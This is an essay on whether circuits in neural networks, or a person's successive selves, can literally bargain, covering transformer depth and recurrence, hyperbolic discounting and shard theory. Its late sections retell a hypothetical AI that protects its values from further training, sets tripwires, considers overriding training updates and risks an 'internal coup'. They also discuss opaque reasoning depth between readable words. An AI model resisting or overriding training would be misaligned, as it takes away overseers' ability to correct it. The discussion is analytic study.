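Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe two channels that carry information between words. Attention lets a layer read what the layer below it computed for earlier words. The other channel is the word that the network produces, which comes back in at the bottom as input to the next forward pass. (Strictly, the network produces pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.)

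Suppose the biscuit circuit is in layer 10 and the fitness circuit is in layer 20. Within one pass, the fitness circuit can read the biscuit circuit's output because layer 10 has already run, but the biscuit circuit can't read the fitness circuit's output. As *Write Back the Δ* (2026) puts it, "later interpretations cannot directly revise earlier states". This remains true when the network processes the next word, because attention also carries results only upwards. Layer 20's results for the first word can reach layer 21 and above for any later word, but never layer 10.

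The one exception is the word the network produces, which carries little information, at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000) for a vocabulary of 100,000. It also leaves out most of what a bargainer would want to know. If the network produces "biscuit", the next pass receives the same word whether its probability was 51% or 99%, so layer 10 receives little information about how strongly the fitness circuit opposed it.

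So in a single pass, the earlier circuit can make one offer but can't act on any answer. If the biscuit circuit pushes for fruit, the later fitness circuit can push for nothing and get 3.5 instead of 3. The fitness circuit is in the position of Schelling's second donor to the Red Cross, except that here the first donor gets no information about what the second one did. If the biscuit circuit could take this into account, it would keep pushing for biscuits.

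A longer exchange within one pass would need more circuits. A second biscuit circuit in layer 30 could read the fitness circuit's output and respond, a second fitness circuit in layer 40 could reply, and so on. A 48-layer network would have room for 24 offers and 24 replies if each move took one layer. But each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so training would have to build each side's preferences, and its skill at pursuing them, into 24 different layers. If each move took several layers to compute, there would be room for fewer moves.

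*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much step-by-step work a network can do between one readable word and the next. The measure is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For the largest of the four Gemma 3 models analysed, the chain has at most 11,662 operations. Routine sums take up part of this chain, which leaves less of it for negotiation. Adding up a list of 4,096 numbers takes 12 operations in a row, and every layer contains several such sums.

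They also note that, under widely believed conjectures, networks of limited depth should struggle to do much planning in one pass. Working out what the other side would do after refusing an offer, and how best to reply, is planning. Training could still store the result of such reasoning in the weights, though the stored result would work only until the terms changed. Similarly, a person can learn that patient bargainers split things about evenly without knowing Rubinstein's proof.

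The prospects for bargaining improve over many words. Every circuit can read each word after it appears, so the biscuit circuit could push for fruit next time if the last choice suggested that the fitness circuit had held back, and for biscuits if it didn't. With one round per word, a 500-word response could contain hundreds of rounds. Both circuits also receive the same word, which matters because Wolitzky found that repetition can deter greedy claims when both people see the same imperfect signal. People could read anything the circuits exchanged this way, because it would pass through the network's written output. The maze-solver receives only the current picture of the maze, so it has less information about earlier choices.

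### What recurrence changes

Some newer networks send results from later layers back to earlier ones without first turning them into words. Tang and Lu (2026) explain in *Turbo Connection* that if layer 20's result for a word fed into layer 10 for the same word, neither layer could run before the other. A network can avoid this problem either by running its layers more than once or by using the result when processing the next word.

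Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a released model that takes the first approach, running its middle layers three times for every word. If both circuits were in those layers, the fitness circuit's first output could affect the biscuit circuit's second run, and each circuit would have three moves before the model produced the word. The repeated layers use the same weights each time, so training would need to build each circuit only once. The circuits could also concede gradually, each shifting a third of its push to fruit on each run and stopping if the other didn't follow, though the fitness circuit would still have the last move.

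Looping changes which layers can affect which others, even when it adds no depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) calculates a looped model's depth as the depth of one loop times the number of loops. By that measure, running 60 layers twice is about as deep as running 120 layers once. But layer 50 can affect layer 10 before the next word appears only in the looped model.

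Thinking Machines Lab also tested a research version with a variable number of loops. When the loop ran three times instead of once, the length of task the model could do without writing out its reasoning rose from 16 seconds to 37. Its results on a test of serial reasoning kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as in training. The extra runs are therefore useful, but these results don't show an exchange between opposed circuits, because solving a problem in more steps would produce the same results without one.

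Some leading models may have this option too. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used looping in part of its Astra model. In response to concerns about the design, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in Sheffield and colleagues). That would allow at most a few extra moves between one word and the next, too few for an extended negotiation.

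Tang and Lu take the second approach, linking the higher layers for each word to the lower layers for the next one. The longest path through the network then grows with the length of the text, so 100 words take it from 48 layers to 4,800 in a 48-layer network. They fine-tuned a small model to say whether a string of up to 70 digits contained an odd number of 1s. The model was right 54% of the time without the links, hardly better than guessing, and 100% of the time with them. For our two circuits, the links would allow a reply with every word, and the reply would no longer have to fit into 17 bits.

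Along with each word, Tirosh and colleagues feed their network its own previous probabilities for up to 1,024 of the most likely words. This would be even more useful to a bargainer, because the biscuit circuit would have access to how close the last decision was and which options were nearly chosen. In a small test, a two-layer network with this feedback learned to keep track of 12 successive shuffles of five items, which an ordinary two-layer network couldn't do even with eight times as much training.

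Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider another kind of recurrence, in which each layer passes a memory from word to word. Information can then move up to later layers or across to later words, but still not down to earlier layers. The fitness circuit in layer 20 would have a record of its own past, but the biscuit circuit in layer 10 would still receive no information from it.

### Whether circuits model one another

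A channel between circuits helps them bargain only if they can use the information it carries. The biscuit circuit needs some prediction of how the fitness circuit will respond, even if it is only that the response will be the same as last time.

One reason to think circuits could bargain is that training adjusts all of them together, so each ends up suited to what the others usually do. If the fitness circuit nearly always holds back when fruit is available, the biscuit circuit will be trained alongside that restraint and may come to behave as if it expected it. People in Young's model likewise reach a stable division without understanding how the other side thinks.

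But a good fit between circuits doesn't adapt when one of them changes. If researchers altered the fitness circuit so that it stopped limiting its own influence, a biscuit circuit that had only adjusted to the old behaviour would behave as before until further training. A gate would respond to the change in the fitness circuit's signal, but it would respond in the same way to any signal of that size, whichever outcome the signal promoted.

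To show that a circuit had more than this, researchers would need to find numbers in it that encode what another circuit favours or would accept. They would then have to change those numbers without changing the other circuit, and see whether the first circuit's influence changed as a bargainer's would. For example, if the numbers were changed to encode that the fitness circuit would accept a biscuit every other day, the biscuit circuit should stop offering fruit.

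No interpretability study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report that one circuit in a network represents another's goals. Researchers mostly publish circuits for particular tasks, with evidence of how their components affect one another. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such representations don't exist, because a study of how a model does arithmetic, for example, is unlikely to find them. Still, it is only a possibility at present that shards anticipate each other's moves.

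### Commitment by weights

Networks seem best placed to meet the commitment condition, because their weights stay fixed once training stops. Suppose the weights make the biscuit circuit push for fruit whenever the fitness circuit does. The biscuit circuit can't break that rule, whereas Schelling's house buyer could still pay the $5,000 and buy the house.

However, the buyer made the bet on purpose, while no circuit chose its weights. Whether this matters depends on what we want commitment to explain. If commitment only has to make a concession dependable, fixed weights are ideal, wherever they came from. But bargainers choose their commitments and show them to the other side. A circuit can do neither, so its fixed rule is as likely to lower its payoff as to raise it. For example, the biscuit circuit's weights might make it push for fruit even when the fitness circuit doesn't, and it would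 then get 1.5 every time.

Fixed weights also hold the circuits to an arrangement only until a training update, which can change every part of the network at once. Suppose both circuits have settled into pushing for fruit, and the designers start rewarding the agent for eating biscuits. Whenever the agent happens to eat one, the update strengthens the push for biscuits and weakens the pushes against them. This happens whether or not either circuit kept to the arrangement, and the fitness circuit cannot retaliate. If the designers reward fruit instead, the update strengthens both pushes for fruit, and neither circuit's concession needs to depend on the other's. In both cases the reward determines the result, regardless of what the outcomes were worth to the circuits.

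Baker's model allows for an even more thorough change. An update alters how many bids each shard has in each context, and possibly also the rule for combining them. Two shards that had reached some balance under the old rule would then operate under a new one.

Sheffield and colleagues observe that backpropagation carries information from a network's output back to its earlier layers in a form other than language. What happens in layer 20 can therefore affect layer 10 during training. But the information passed back is the gradient of the shared loss, which the training algorithm uses to change layer 10's weights. The fitness circuit has no control over this gradient, and layer 10 can't block the resulting change. Some experimental systems run backpropagation while working on a task, so their weights may change even from one paragraph to the next.

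Baker doubted in 2022 that trained agents were advanced enough for commitment devices, but agents have become far more capable since then. An agent that can write instructions to itself, or set a limit it can't later remove, has a commitment device in the ordinary sense. But the device belongs to the whole agent, which can bind itself without any of its circuits making a commitment to another. To have its own device, a circuit would need to influence what the network does or learns later, and use that influence to make its concessions depend on the other circuit's. Nothing in the layout of an ordinary network lets a circuit do this, though a value that could foresee how training would change it might manage to.

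## Whether a person bargains with later selves

People often limit their own future conduct. They put the alarm clock across the room or leave their bank cards at home, and sometimes they simply resolve to behave better and then do. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks such resolutions work because a person's successive selves have reached something like a bargain. Udell cites Ainslie's theory as a precedent for negotiating shards. But Ainslie's bargain is between one person's selves at different times, whereas shards are parts of one agent at the same time.

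### How a preference reverses

In standard economic models, a reward loses the same proportion of its value for every day of delay. Suppose the loss is 10% a day, and someone can have £50 on a certain date or £100 five days later. When the £50 is available at once, the £100 is worth about £59. Ten days earlier, the two are worth about £17 and £21. The £100 is always worth more by the same ratio, so the person never changes their mind.

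Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that value really falls in inverse proportion to delay. This is called hyperbolic discounting, after the shape of the curve. A simple version, with the delay in days, is:

value = amount / (1 + delay)

| Days until the £50 | Value of the £50 | Value of the £100 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.3 | £100 |
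| 4 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 2 | 16.7 | 12.5 | £50 |
| 0 | 50 | 16.7 | £50 |

From ten days away, the person plans to wait for the £100. Four days before the £50 is due, the person values the two equally, and from then on prefers the £50. This preference changes even though the person has learned nothing new about either reward.

People and pigeons both show such reversals. In one experiment Ainslie cites, people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years often didn't prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six.

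Harrison and Lau, in *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?*, suspect that many such results arise because people who take money today over more money next month doubt that the experimenter will pay them later. Delaying both payments makes them about equally doubtful. In one set of experiments, offering the earlier payment immediately instead of after 30 days raised people's apparent discount rates by an average of 28 percentage points. In a large field experiment in Denmark that delayed both payments, the rates hardly varied with the length of the wait.

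In *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics* (2005), a reply to critics, Ainslie called the evidence for hyperbolic discounting "overwhelming". Distrust of the experimenter doesn't easily explain the results with pigeons, or preference reversals when even the earlier payment is a year away. But the Danish results suggest that many adults handle money quite consistently. This is compatible with Ainslie's view that people start with steep discount curves and learn patience later, but he has to explain how they learn it.

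### From reversals to a prisoner's dilemma

Someone who expects their preference to reverse can act before it does, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. This doesn't require bargaining, since pigeons have learned to peck a key whose only effect was to prevent a later choice between a small, immediate amount of food and a larger, delayed one. But people also turn down a drink that is within reach, and Ainslie wants to explain how they do it when nothing prevents them from drinking.

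His explanation starts from the fact that temptations recur. Suppose the choice between £50 and £100 comes up five times, at ten-day intervals, and the first £50 is two days away. In the first choice alone, the £50 is worth more than the £100, 16.7 against 12.5. But if one decision settled all five choices, the £100s would be worth more in total, 26.3 against 25.4.

The result changes because hyperbolic curves flatten out, so distant rewards keep enough value to add up. In Ainslie's example, a person expects four rewards of 10, the first in ten days and the others at ten-day intervals. If the first is valued at 1, all four together are worth 2.15 on a hyperbolic curve but 1.11 on an exponential curve, which falls by the same proportion each day. With exponential curves, choosing for a whole series also never reverses the choice a person would make for a single pair, because adding more pairs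 multiplies both totals by the same factor.

Ainslie and a colleague found the effect in rats, which chose the larger of two amounts of sugar water more often when one choice fixed the next three trials. The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found that students were also more willing to wait for larger sums of money when they made five choices at once rather than one at a time. They found the same effect with slices of pizza.

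Outside a laboratory, though, nobody makes a person choose for the whole series. Two days before the first £50, the possible plans are worth this much:

| First choice | Other four choices | Total value now |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | £100 each time | 30.5 |
| £100 | £100 each time | 26.3 |
| £50 | £50 each time | 25.4 |
| £100 | £50 each time | 21.2 |

The most attractive plan is to give in this time and wait every time after that. Taking the £50 now adds 4.2 to the total whatever the later selves do, yet waiting every time is worth more than giving in every time, so the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. If the series has no fixed end, each later self will face much the same dilemma, and a person who reasons this way will keep giving in while planning to wait the next time.

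Ainslie's solution is that people don't know for certain what they will do next time, and their present choice is one of the best clues. A recovering alcoholic who takes a drink tonight has less reason to expect to be sober next month. Without that expectation, there is little reason to refuse tonight's drink. The whole series of later rewards therefore depends on the present choice, even though nothing physically connects them.

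How strong the evidence has to be depends on how many choices remain and how soon the £50 is available. In the table, refusing the first £50 loses 4.2 in value, and four later £100s are worth 5.1 more than four later £50s. If the later choices all go the same way, refusing is worthwhile only when it makes later restraint at least 81 percentage points more likely. With nine later choices, 51 points would be enough. If the £50 were available immediately, it would take about 1,500 choices, spread over more than forty years, before refusing was worthwhile, even if one decision settled them all. So the mechanism can't overcome every temptation on a curve this steep.

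Ainslie supports the idea with a thought experiment about a smoker who is trying to quit. If an angel tells her she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, refusing a cigarette today would be pointless. If the angel instead tells her she will never smoke again after today, one more cigarette would be harmless. She has a reason to refuse only while her future is uncertain and her choice could affect it.

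Experiments offer some support too. Kirby and Guastello told a third group of students, who chose one week at a time, that their present choice was the best indication of their later ones. These students waited for the larger reward more often than those who chose weekly without the hint, but less often than those who chose all five at once. In a later experiment, a similar hint made smokers, but not non-smokers, more patient.

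The theory also explains why some resolutions are easier to keep than others. An alcoholic who decides that New Year's Eve doesn't count may go on to excuse a birthday, or a Saturday. But the line between some drinking and none is clear, so crossing it is hard to explain away. Dieters have no such line, because they have to eat something and can easily swap one diet for another. Ainslie reports that about half of alcoholics eventually quit, while only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off.

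### Prediction without an opponent

Ainslie (2012), in *Sophisticated Bargaining among Internal Interests*, compares the will to stick to a diet with the "will" of nations not to use nuclear weapons. He calls it "a bargaining situation, not an organ". On this view, incentives are enough to explain willpower, so no separate faculty is needed. But a nation may be able to strike back after a nuclear attack, while a later self can't do anything to an earlier one.

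The philosopher Edward McClennen looked for the terms of a fair bargain between a person's "time-defined selves". Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that by the time the later self acts, the earlier one is no longer there to respond. If Monday's self gives up a drink, Tuesday's self benefits from a clear head but cannot return the favour.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma adds that nobody consulted the later self. In her example, you agree to attend a conference in a beautiful city on condition that you work in the evenings. Once there, you would rather have a cocktail by the beach. You might feel that you owe it to your earlier self to work, but that self made the deal before your present self was around to accept it. Similarly, if a neighbour harvests your field while you nap, you don't owe the neighbour a harvest in return. And if the earlier self was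 just you, you have changed your mind, which people are normally free to do.

Ainslie grants that a future self "is not motivated to retaliate", but replies that lost confidence poses the same threat. The alcoholic fears that after one drink she will stop believing in her sobriety and then stop protecting it. This makes restraint conditional in both directions, since today's self holds back because later selves probably will, and they will hold back partly because today's self did.

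But a person can lose confidence without there being another party to a bargain. A runner who misses a month of training may give up hope of finishing a marathon and stop training, even though nobody has punished the runner for breaking a deal. In *The will* (2005), a commentary, the philosopher Luca Ferrero agrees that commitments get part of their force from what present action predicts, but argues that this is true independently of any analogy with bargaining between people. He is unconvinced by the picture of the will as a competition, whether between interests or short-lived selves.

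The angel thought experiment can't settle this dispute. A smoker who was only predicting her future would smoke after hearing either message, and so would one who was bargaining, because there is no reason to concede anything when the other side will act the same way regardless. A better test is a lapse that doesn't predict further lapses, such as heavy drinking by someone who was taking a medicine that causes cravings and has since stopped taking it for good. People who have been let down by a partner often withhold cooperation for a while, even if the partner is unlikely to do it again. A later self that doesn't retaliate has no reason to withhold cooperation in this way, so on Ainslie's own account only the forecast of future drinking should matter.

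Ainslie's *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* calls bargaining "a recursive self-prediction process". It is recursive because the forecast and the choice depend on each other. Ainslie and Ferrero therefore disagree less about what happens in a person's head than about whether "bargaining" is a good name for it.

The name does draw attention to something that plain forecasting leaves out, which is that the present self has to anticipate what a later self with different preferences will accept. Someone looking for a loophole, for example, wants an exception that will satisfy tonight's craving without damaging tomorrow's resolve. New Year's Eve may work, because tomorrow's self will probably accept that it comes only once a year, but "I felt like it" won't. The diners at the restaurant table had to anticipate one another in much the same way. This is the part of the theory most like bargaining,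 although the later self still can't make a counter-offer.

Such bargaining is also hard to observe. *Problems with internalization* (2005), another commentary on Ainslie, warns that his theory becomes less testable when it takes concepts that get their meaning from overt behaviour and applies them inside the person. Unlike offers between two people, a person's sense of what tomorrow's self would excuse mostly leaves no record that others can check. Ainslie admits that people rarely report treating their choices as test cases unless a thought experiment draws this out.

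### Planning and teamwork

If resolutions aren't bargains, something else must make them hold. Bratman's answer is that people are planners, and a plan settles a question so that the person can work out the details. Suppose you decide in the afternoon how you will answer certain questions at an interview that evening. You rely on your evening self to carry out the decision, and your evening self fills in the details to fit it. Bratman compares this to two people doing something together, and says that you metaphorically act "together" with yourself.

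He notes that the comparison has limits. Two people who act together can influence each other, but your evening self can't influence your afternoon self. Your expectations about the evening can affect you in the afternoon, but you already have them by then. Planning doesn't require influence in both directions or selves that want different things, so it isn't a kind of bargaining.

Bratman's account works well for cases with little temptation. In an example he takes from Sartre, a young man has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He can't rank the two, so he could decide one way today and the other way tomorrow, and each choice would express something he values. Sticking to the first decision gives his life a unity that switching would break, and this reason for sticking to it doesn't depend on a forecast of repeated lapses.

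Ainslie objects to the view, held by Bratman and some other philosophers, that willpower is a matter of not reconsidering earlier plans. People sometimes do reconsider a plan with the temptation in front of them, see exactly what they will miss, and keep to the plan anyway. Some even make a new resolution at that moment. Ainslie thinks only a present incentive can explain this, and staking the later rewards on the present choice provides one.

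The philosopher Natalie Gold shares Ainslie's starting point. In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, she treats giving up smoking as a prisoner's dilemma in which each momentary self would most like to smoke today and have the others abstain. She compares it with Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens first would have no reason to return it afterwards. The other farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

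Gold, in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, works through an example by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. You go to the cinema every Saturday, and the next four films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to you. You have to miss one of them to write a report. You would lose least by missing the first. But if each Saturday's self counts its own film double, the first self compares missing a film worth 6 with missing next week's, worth 5, and puts the report off. The second compares 10 with 8 and the third 16 with 13, so they put it off too. You write the report on the fourth Saturday and miss the best film.

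A self that foresaw all this would still put the report off for a week, because it would expect the second self to write it to avoid a worse loss later. Standard decision theory allows for remedies such as betting a colleague that you will finish in the first week, or tearing up your ticket, but not for simply deciding to stay in.

In Gold's solution, the first self asks what the person over time should do, rather than "What should I do now?", and then does its part. The best plan for the whole month is to miss the film worth 3, so the first self stays in and writes. This is team reasoning, which theorists first developed to explain cooperation in groups. The first self gives up the film because that is its part of the best plan. It doesn't demand anything in return, and it would make no sense for it to hold out for better terms from its own team.

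Gold adds that dividing people into momentary selves is only a way of modelling choices and implies nothing about what a person is made of. Ainslie and Gault (1997), in *Intention isn't indivisible*, similarly deny that the bargaining model requires interacting parts within the person. Ferrero's later work moves further from both bargaining and incentives. Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, argues that the ability to settle one's future conduct in advance matters because it allows activities with a new kind of structure in time.

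### Selves that come back

The objection that an earlier self is gone applies to momentary selves, each of which exists only once. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, instead observes that people often behave as if "two selves were alternately in command". One wants a cigarette, and the other wants never to smoke, whichever self is in command. Ordinary changes of mood aren't like this, because someone who wants breakfast now can still plan a sensible dinner. Schelling's smoker has no referee who treats both selves fairly. Schelling himself would pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected, because he knows he will want to watch the late film.

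Selves that alternate can reward and punish each other. Suppose a sober self is in charge in the mornings and a drinking self in the evenings. If the evening self stops at two glasses, the morning self leaves the bottle in the cupboard; if not, it pours the rest away. Both will be back tomorrow, and both may prefer two glasses a night to a daily struggle over the bottle. Each gives something up only as long as the other does, and each can see whether the other has done its share. If there really are two selves here, their arrangement meets every condition for bargaining.

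Schelling preferred not to say whether a person really has several selves. The philosopher Jon Elster asked directly whether the self is divided "without metaphor". Jamison and Wegener say that it is, at least over time. They propose that people treat their future selves as separate persons "in terms of actual brain systems", and that choices over time are literally strategic interactions between several agents. Their evidence is that imagining oneself in the future engages brain systems similar to those used for thinking about other people. That might show how people predict their future selves, but it doesn't show how a later self could respond to an earlier one.

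Bargaining depends less on whether the division is fundamental than on whether each side has its own preferences and can refuse. Successive selves meet these two conditions better than the circuits of a network do. The self in control has the person's full intelligence and the use of the whole body. It can compare several possible settlements, anticipate what a later self will excuse, and reject an agreement to stay sober by pouring a drink. Its fallback is also clear, because without an agreement the person keeps giving in. A circuit that makes choosing biscuits more likely may have no ranking of the alternatives and no way to refuse any of them.

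Two circuits that can each read the network's latest word could respond to each other repeatedly, whereas Monday's self is gone by the time Tuesday's self acts. Circuits can also be bound more tightly than successive selves, because a circuit can't depart from its weights, while the next self can always break a resolution.

Ainslie describes bargaining between the person who chooses today and the person who will choose tomorrow, but not between motives that are active at the same time. He rejects models in which a patient part of the brain restrains an impulsive one, and argues that all of a person's motives meet in "a single marketplace of choice", where the option with the highest expected reward, after discounting, wins. That resembles shards bidding for an action. His bargains between successive selves are therefore a poor precedent for a treaty between two shards that are active at the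 same moment.

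## Deals among values that can plan and reflect

Someone who wants to eat less sugar may take a route through the supermarket that avoids the sweets aisle. In shard theory's terms, a shard for health has predicted what would activate a shard for sweets and prevented it. Most shards probably can't do this, since Pope and Turner think the typical shard optimises only in the way a bacterium does. But a value that can foresee what other values will do has one of the abilities a bargainer needs, so if any parts of an agent make literal deals, values like this are the most likely to.

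### Steering around a rival

Udell gives two weightier examples in *Shard Theory*. In the first, a person who dislikes their own egotistical streak has an offer from a top law school. A career at a big firm would pay well, and the money would help with the person's other goals, but the person turns the offer down because that environment would keep rewarding the egotism and so strengthen it. On Udell's account, the other shards use their joint control to refuse "while they still have a veto".

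The second example is heroin. Most people avoid it even though they know it would activate their reward circuitry massively. They foresee that a shard for heroin would take over and that they would then neglect the rest of what they care about.

Chan's summary of shard theory describes how this kind of steering could change an agent over time. If a planning shard for health keeps the agent out of sweet shops, the sweets shard doesn't fire there, so reward can't strengthen it. The planning shard, however, keeps contributing to behaviour that earns rewards. Training methods that tend to remove unneeded circuits would probably speed up this change.

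Chan illustrates this with a toy model in which each shard has one logit, and a softmax gives the probability that the agent follows that shard. If both shards start with a logit of 1, the agent follows each half the time. If reward then raises only the planning shard's logit, to 4, the agent follows the sweets shard just 5% of the time.

Starving a rival in this way takes foresight and control over what it encounters, but no agreement. The sweets shard gets nothing for its loss and has no opportunity to object. Under an agreement, the health shard might allow a visit to the sweets aisle on Saturdays as long as cravings stayed out of the week's planning, and go back to avoiding the aisle if they didn't. A shard that becomes active only at the sight of sweets couldn't keep its side of this deal, because it would need some influence on weekdays and would have to hold back for the sake of Saturday's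 visit.

Udell's examples don't involve agreements with the rival either. Someone who has never taken heroin has no heroin shard to make a deal with. In the law-school case, the decision goes against the person's wish for money. If the shards formed a literal coalition, that wish would have agreed to the loss in return for something, whereas if influences merely add, the other values outweighed it. Udell's description of the shards' collective control fits both explanations.

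A bargain is more likely if both shards can plan. Suppose a work shard keeps the agent away from parties and a friendship shard keeps it away from the office on Fridays, each to stop the other from gaining strength. Both might prefer a truce in which the agent goes to one party a week and otherwise works undisturbed. Either shard could resume interfering if the other broke the truce, and this mutual interference would be the fallback that a bargain needs.

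### The same caution with only one goal

A reader of Udell's overview objected that an agent would avoid law school and heroin whether or not its shards formed a coalition, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason not to become something that no longer pursues that goal. The reader accepted that the two examples count against the idea that people's goal is reward itself.

Suppose a person's only goal is to give money to charity. The person earns £50,000 a year and gives away a tenth, or £5,000. A law career would double the salary but has a 60% chance of making the person too selfish to give anything. The expected donation is then 40% of £10,000, or £4,000, so the person turns the career down. This refusal makes sense even for an agent with a fixed utility function, if the agent takes into account how the career would change its later choices. Udell finds such a refusal mysterious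 for an agent of this kind, because money is useful for so many goals.

The reader also described how a brain could come to plan like this without any negotiation. One shard might contain part of a model of the world because it once guided a baby crawling around a room. Another might be good at searching because it learned to find the right word. Together they could plan, even though neither could think strategically alone, and reward would strengthen the habit of using them together. The planner might also have no discrete parts.

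In an earlier note, Udell suggested that coalitions of shards could discover the strategy of keeping rivals inactive. A commenter doubted that "sophisticated game theory happens between shards in the brain" and that an AI would preserve its values through coalitions. A single shard that chose actions by their expected results might preserve them instead, or many shards might merge into something that did. The commenter still considered the coalition claims interesting, testable predictions.

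The refusal alone fits either account, so a test would have to remove a concession, as in the example of the kitchen and the hall. If the wish for money yielded on law school in exchange for control over some other decision, taking away that control should make the person reconsider law school.

Another critic complained that the theory does not explain how shards as simple as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" develop into shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell whether training would produce several planners that could bargain or one planner that takes several values into account.

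### The values handshake

In a 2022 essay, Turner tells a story in which an AI reaches the second of these stages. Its designers want it to value diamonds, a goal Turner chose because human values are more complex. Turner made up details to make the story concrete and expected many of them to be wrong.

The AI first learns about the world from a large dataset. The designers then reward it for approaching diamonds, and later for completing tasks such as mazes and chess games, each of which ends near a diamond. The AI develops a strong diamond-shard, with subshards for acquiring, producing, seeing and being near diamonds. It also develops shards for power, games and reward, and a weak one for human approval.

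These shards make its behaviour inconsistent. When a diamond is nearby, the subshard for seeing diamonds may lead the AI to look at it, even if this means missing a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. The AI could have acquired the 100 first and looked at the nearby diamond afterwards.

To correct such mistakes, the AI needs a model of itself. Turner compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when near a bag of them. If the person doesn't allow for this, they will wrongly predict that they will walk past a bag on the way out without eating any. An AI trained to predict its own observations therefore has to learn which situations activate which shards. In the story, it also learns how further training is likely to change them.

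The AI now has its own alignment problem. Seeking power helps with so many tasks that training keeps strengthening the power-shard, and new situations might activate that shard more strongly than training did. Some shards might also suddenly push for a self-modification that gives them more influence, which Turner calls an "internal coup". The AI might guard against this with tripwires that restore an earlier version if its values drift. It might also limit how strongly each shard can activate, or find a way to override training updates.

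A limit like this could make a deal between shards credible, because a shard that had accepted a smaller share couldn't later take more. The circuits of an ordinary network have no such device. But a dominant diamond-shard could use the same limit only to protect itself, so the limit's presence wouldn't show that the shards had agreed to anything.

Finally, the AI rewrites itself to act consistently. Turner argues that this can be a Pareto improvement, which benefits some of the shards and harms none. The AI ends up with a single utility function that applies in every situation. Turner calls this step a values handshake "not among agents, but among the shards of value" active at the time.

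The idea originally concerned separate agents. *Values handshakes*, a 2021 entry on the forum LessWrong, takes its example from the writer Scott Alexander. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another into thumbtacks. If they fought, each would risk total defeat, and even the winner would have spent resources on weapons and might be too weak to resist a third party. The loser might also destroy everything out of spite or strategy. If both can predict that the first has a 60% chance of winning, they can instead replace themselves with one AI that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

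Those two AIs could literally bargain. Each has its own goal, can refuse to merge, and would face a war if it refused. Rewriting their programs would make the deal hold, as long as each can trust the other to go through with the rewrite.

In Turner's diamond example, by contrast, no shard has to concede much. The subshard for seeing diamonds is satisfied a little later, but there are more diamonds to see. A defender of shard theory describes an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds, and daydreams about dogs when it should be working. If it stopped daydreaming, it could have more of both. In both cases, the agent only has to notice the improvement to make it, much as Schelling's parachutists only had to find the same bridge.

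The same is true of a less overt kind of agreement in Udell's overview, in which shards look for one moral rule that they can all follow. Each shard judges the rule only by the situations in which that shard is active. Suppose one shard cares about honesty when a friend asks for advice, and another cares about kindness when someone is grieving. A rule that prescribes honesty in the first situation and kindness in the second suits both. Udell calls this harvesting "gains from trade", but neither shard has given anything up. They would have something to bargain over only if a grieving friend asked for advice, because both shards would then be active.

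Shards with a shared interest in consistency can still disagree about which utility function to adopt. A dog shard and a diamond shard might each do better than daydreaming under either a function that gives most weight to dogs or one that gives most weight to diamonds. They would then need a deal to settle the weights.

### Dividing the future

Leon Lang, who wrote a guide to shard theory's claims, interpreted the handshake as an agreement to divide the future according to each shard's chance of winning an outright fight. He was unsure whether this would happen and thought the idea went well beyond the evidence.

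Suppose the future contains 100 units of resources, and values A and B each want as many as possible for their own purposes. A would have a 70% chance of winning a fight and B a 30% chance, but the fight would destroy 20 units. On average, fighting would get A 70% of the remaining 80 units, or 56 units.

| | Units for A | Units for B |
|---|---|---|
| Fight (on average) | 56 | 24 |
| Division by chance of winning | 70 | 30 |
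| Nash's solution | 66 | 34 |

Both values do better under Lang's division than by fighting, but A gets 14 of the 20 units saved and B gets 6. Nash's solution gives each of them 10, because either could prevent the whole saving by refusing the deal. If the fight would destroy half the resources, the fallbacks drop to 35 and 15, and Nash's solution changes to 60–40. Lang's division stays at 70–30 because it depends only on each side's chance of winning. So under Nash's solution, the weaker side gets a larger share as fighting becomes more destructive.

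Turning a division into a utility function is also harder than it looks. Suppose the merged agent maximises 0.7 times A's units plus 0.3 times B's. Each unit is worth more to the total if it goes to A, so A gets all 100 and B would have done better to fight. A rule that does produce the agreed division is to maximise

0.7 × log(A's units) + 0.3 × log(B's units)

Under this rule, the more A has, the less each further unit for A matters, and the total is highest at 70 and 30. The 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks needs the same care.

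Turner also expects the values to gain from specialisation. Some comets might be better for making diamonds and others for staples. The plain sum could then leave B with something. A comet that could provide either one unit for A or three for B would add 0.7 to the total if it went to A and 0.9 if it went to B. But B would depend on there being enough such comets, and a value that could refuse a utility function would want to check this first.

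It is also unclear why the terms of a deal between shards should depend on who would win a fight. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs go to war if they don't reach a deal, but the AI in Turner's story presumably just remains inconsistent if its shards don't reach one. Suppose its present inconsistency gives shards A and B 40 units each and wastes another 20, and that A would probably win a fight. If continued inconsistency is the fallback, Nash's bargaining solution splits the 100 units evenly. A's chance of winning matters only if A can credibly threaten to start a fight, perhaps through an internal coup.

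### A compromise without parties

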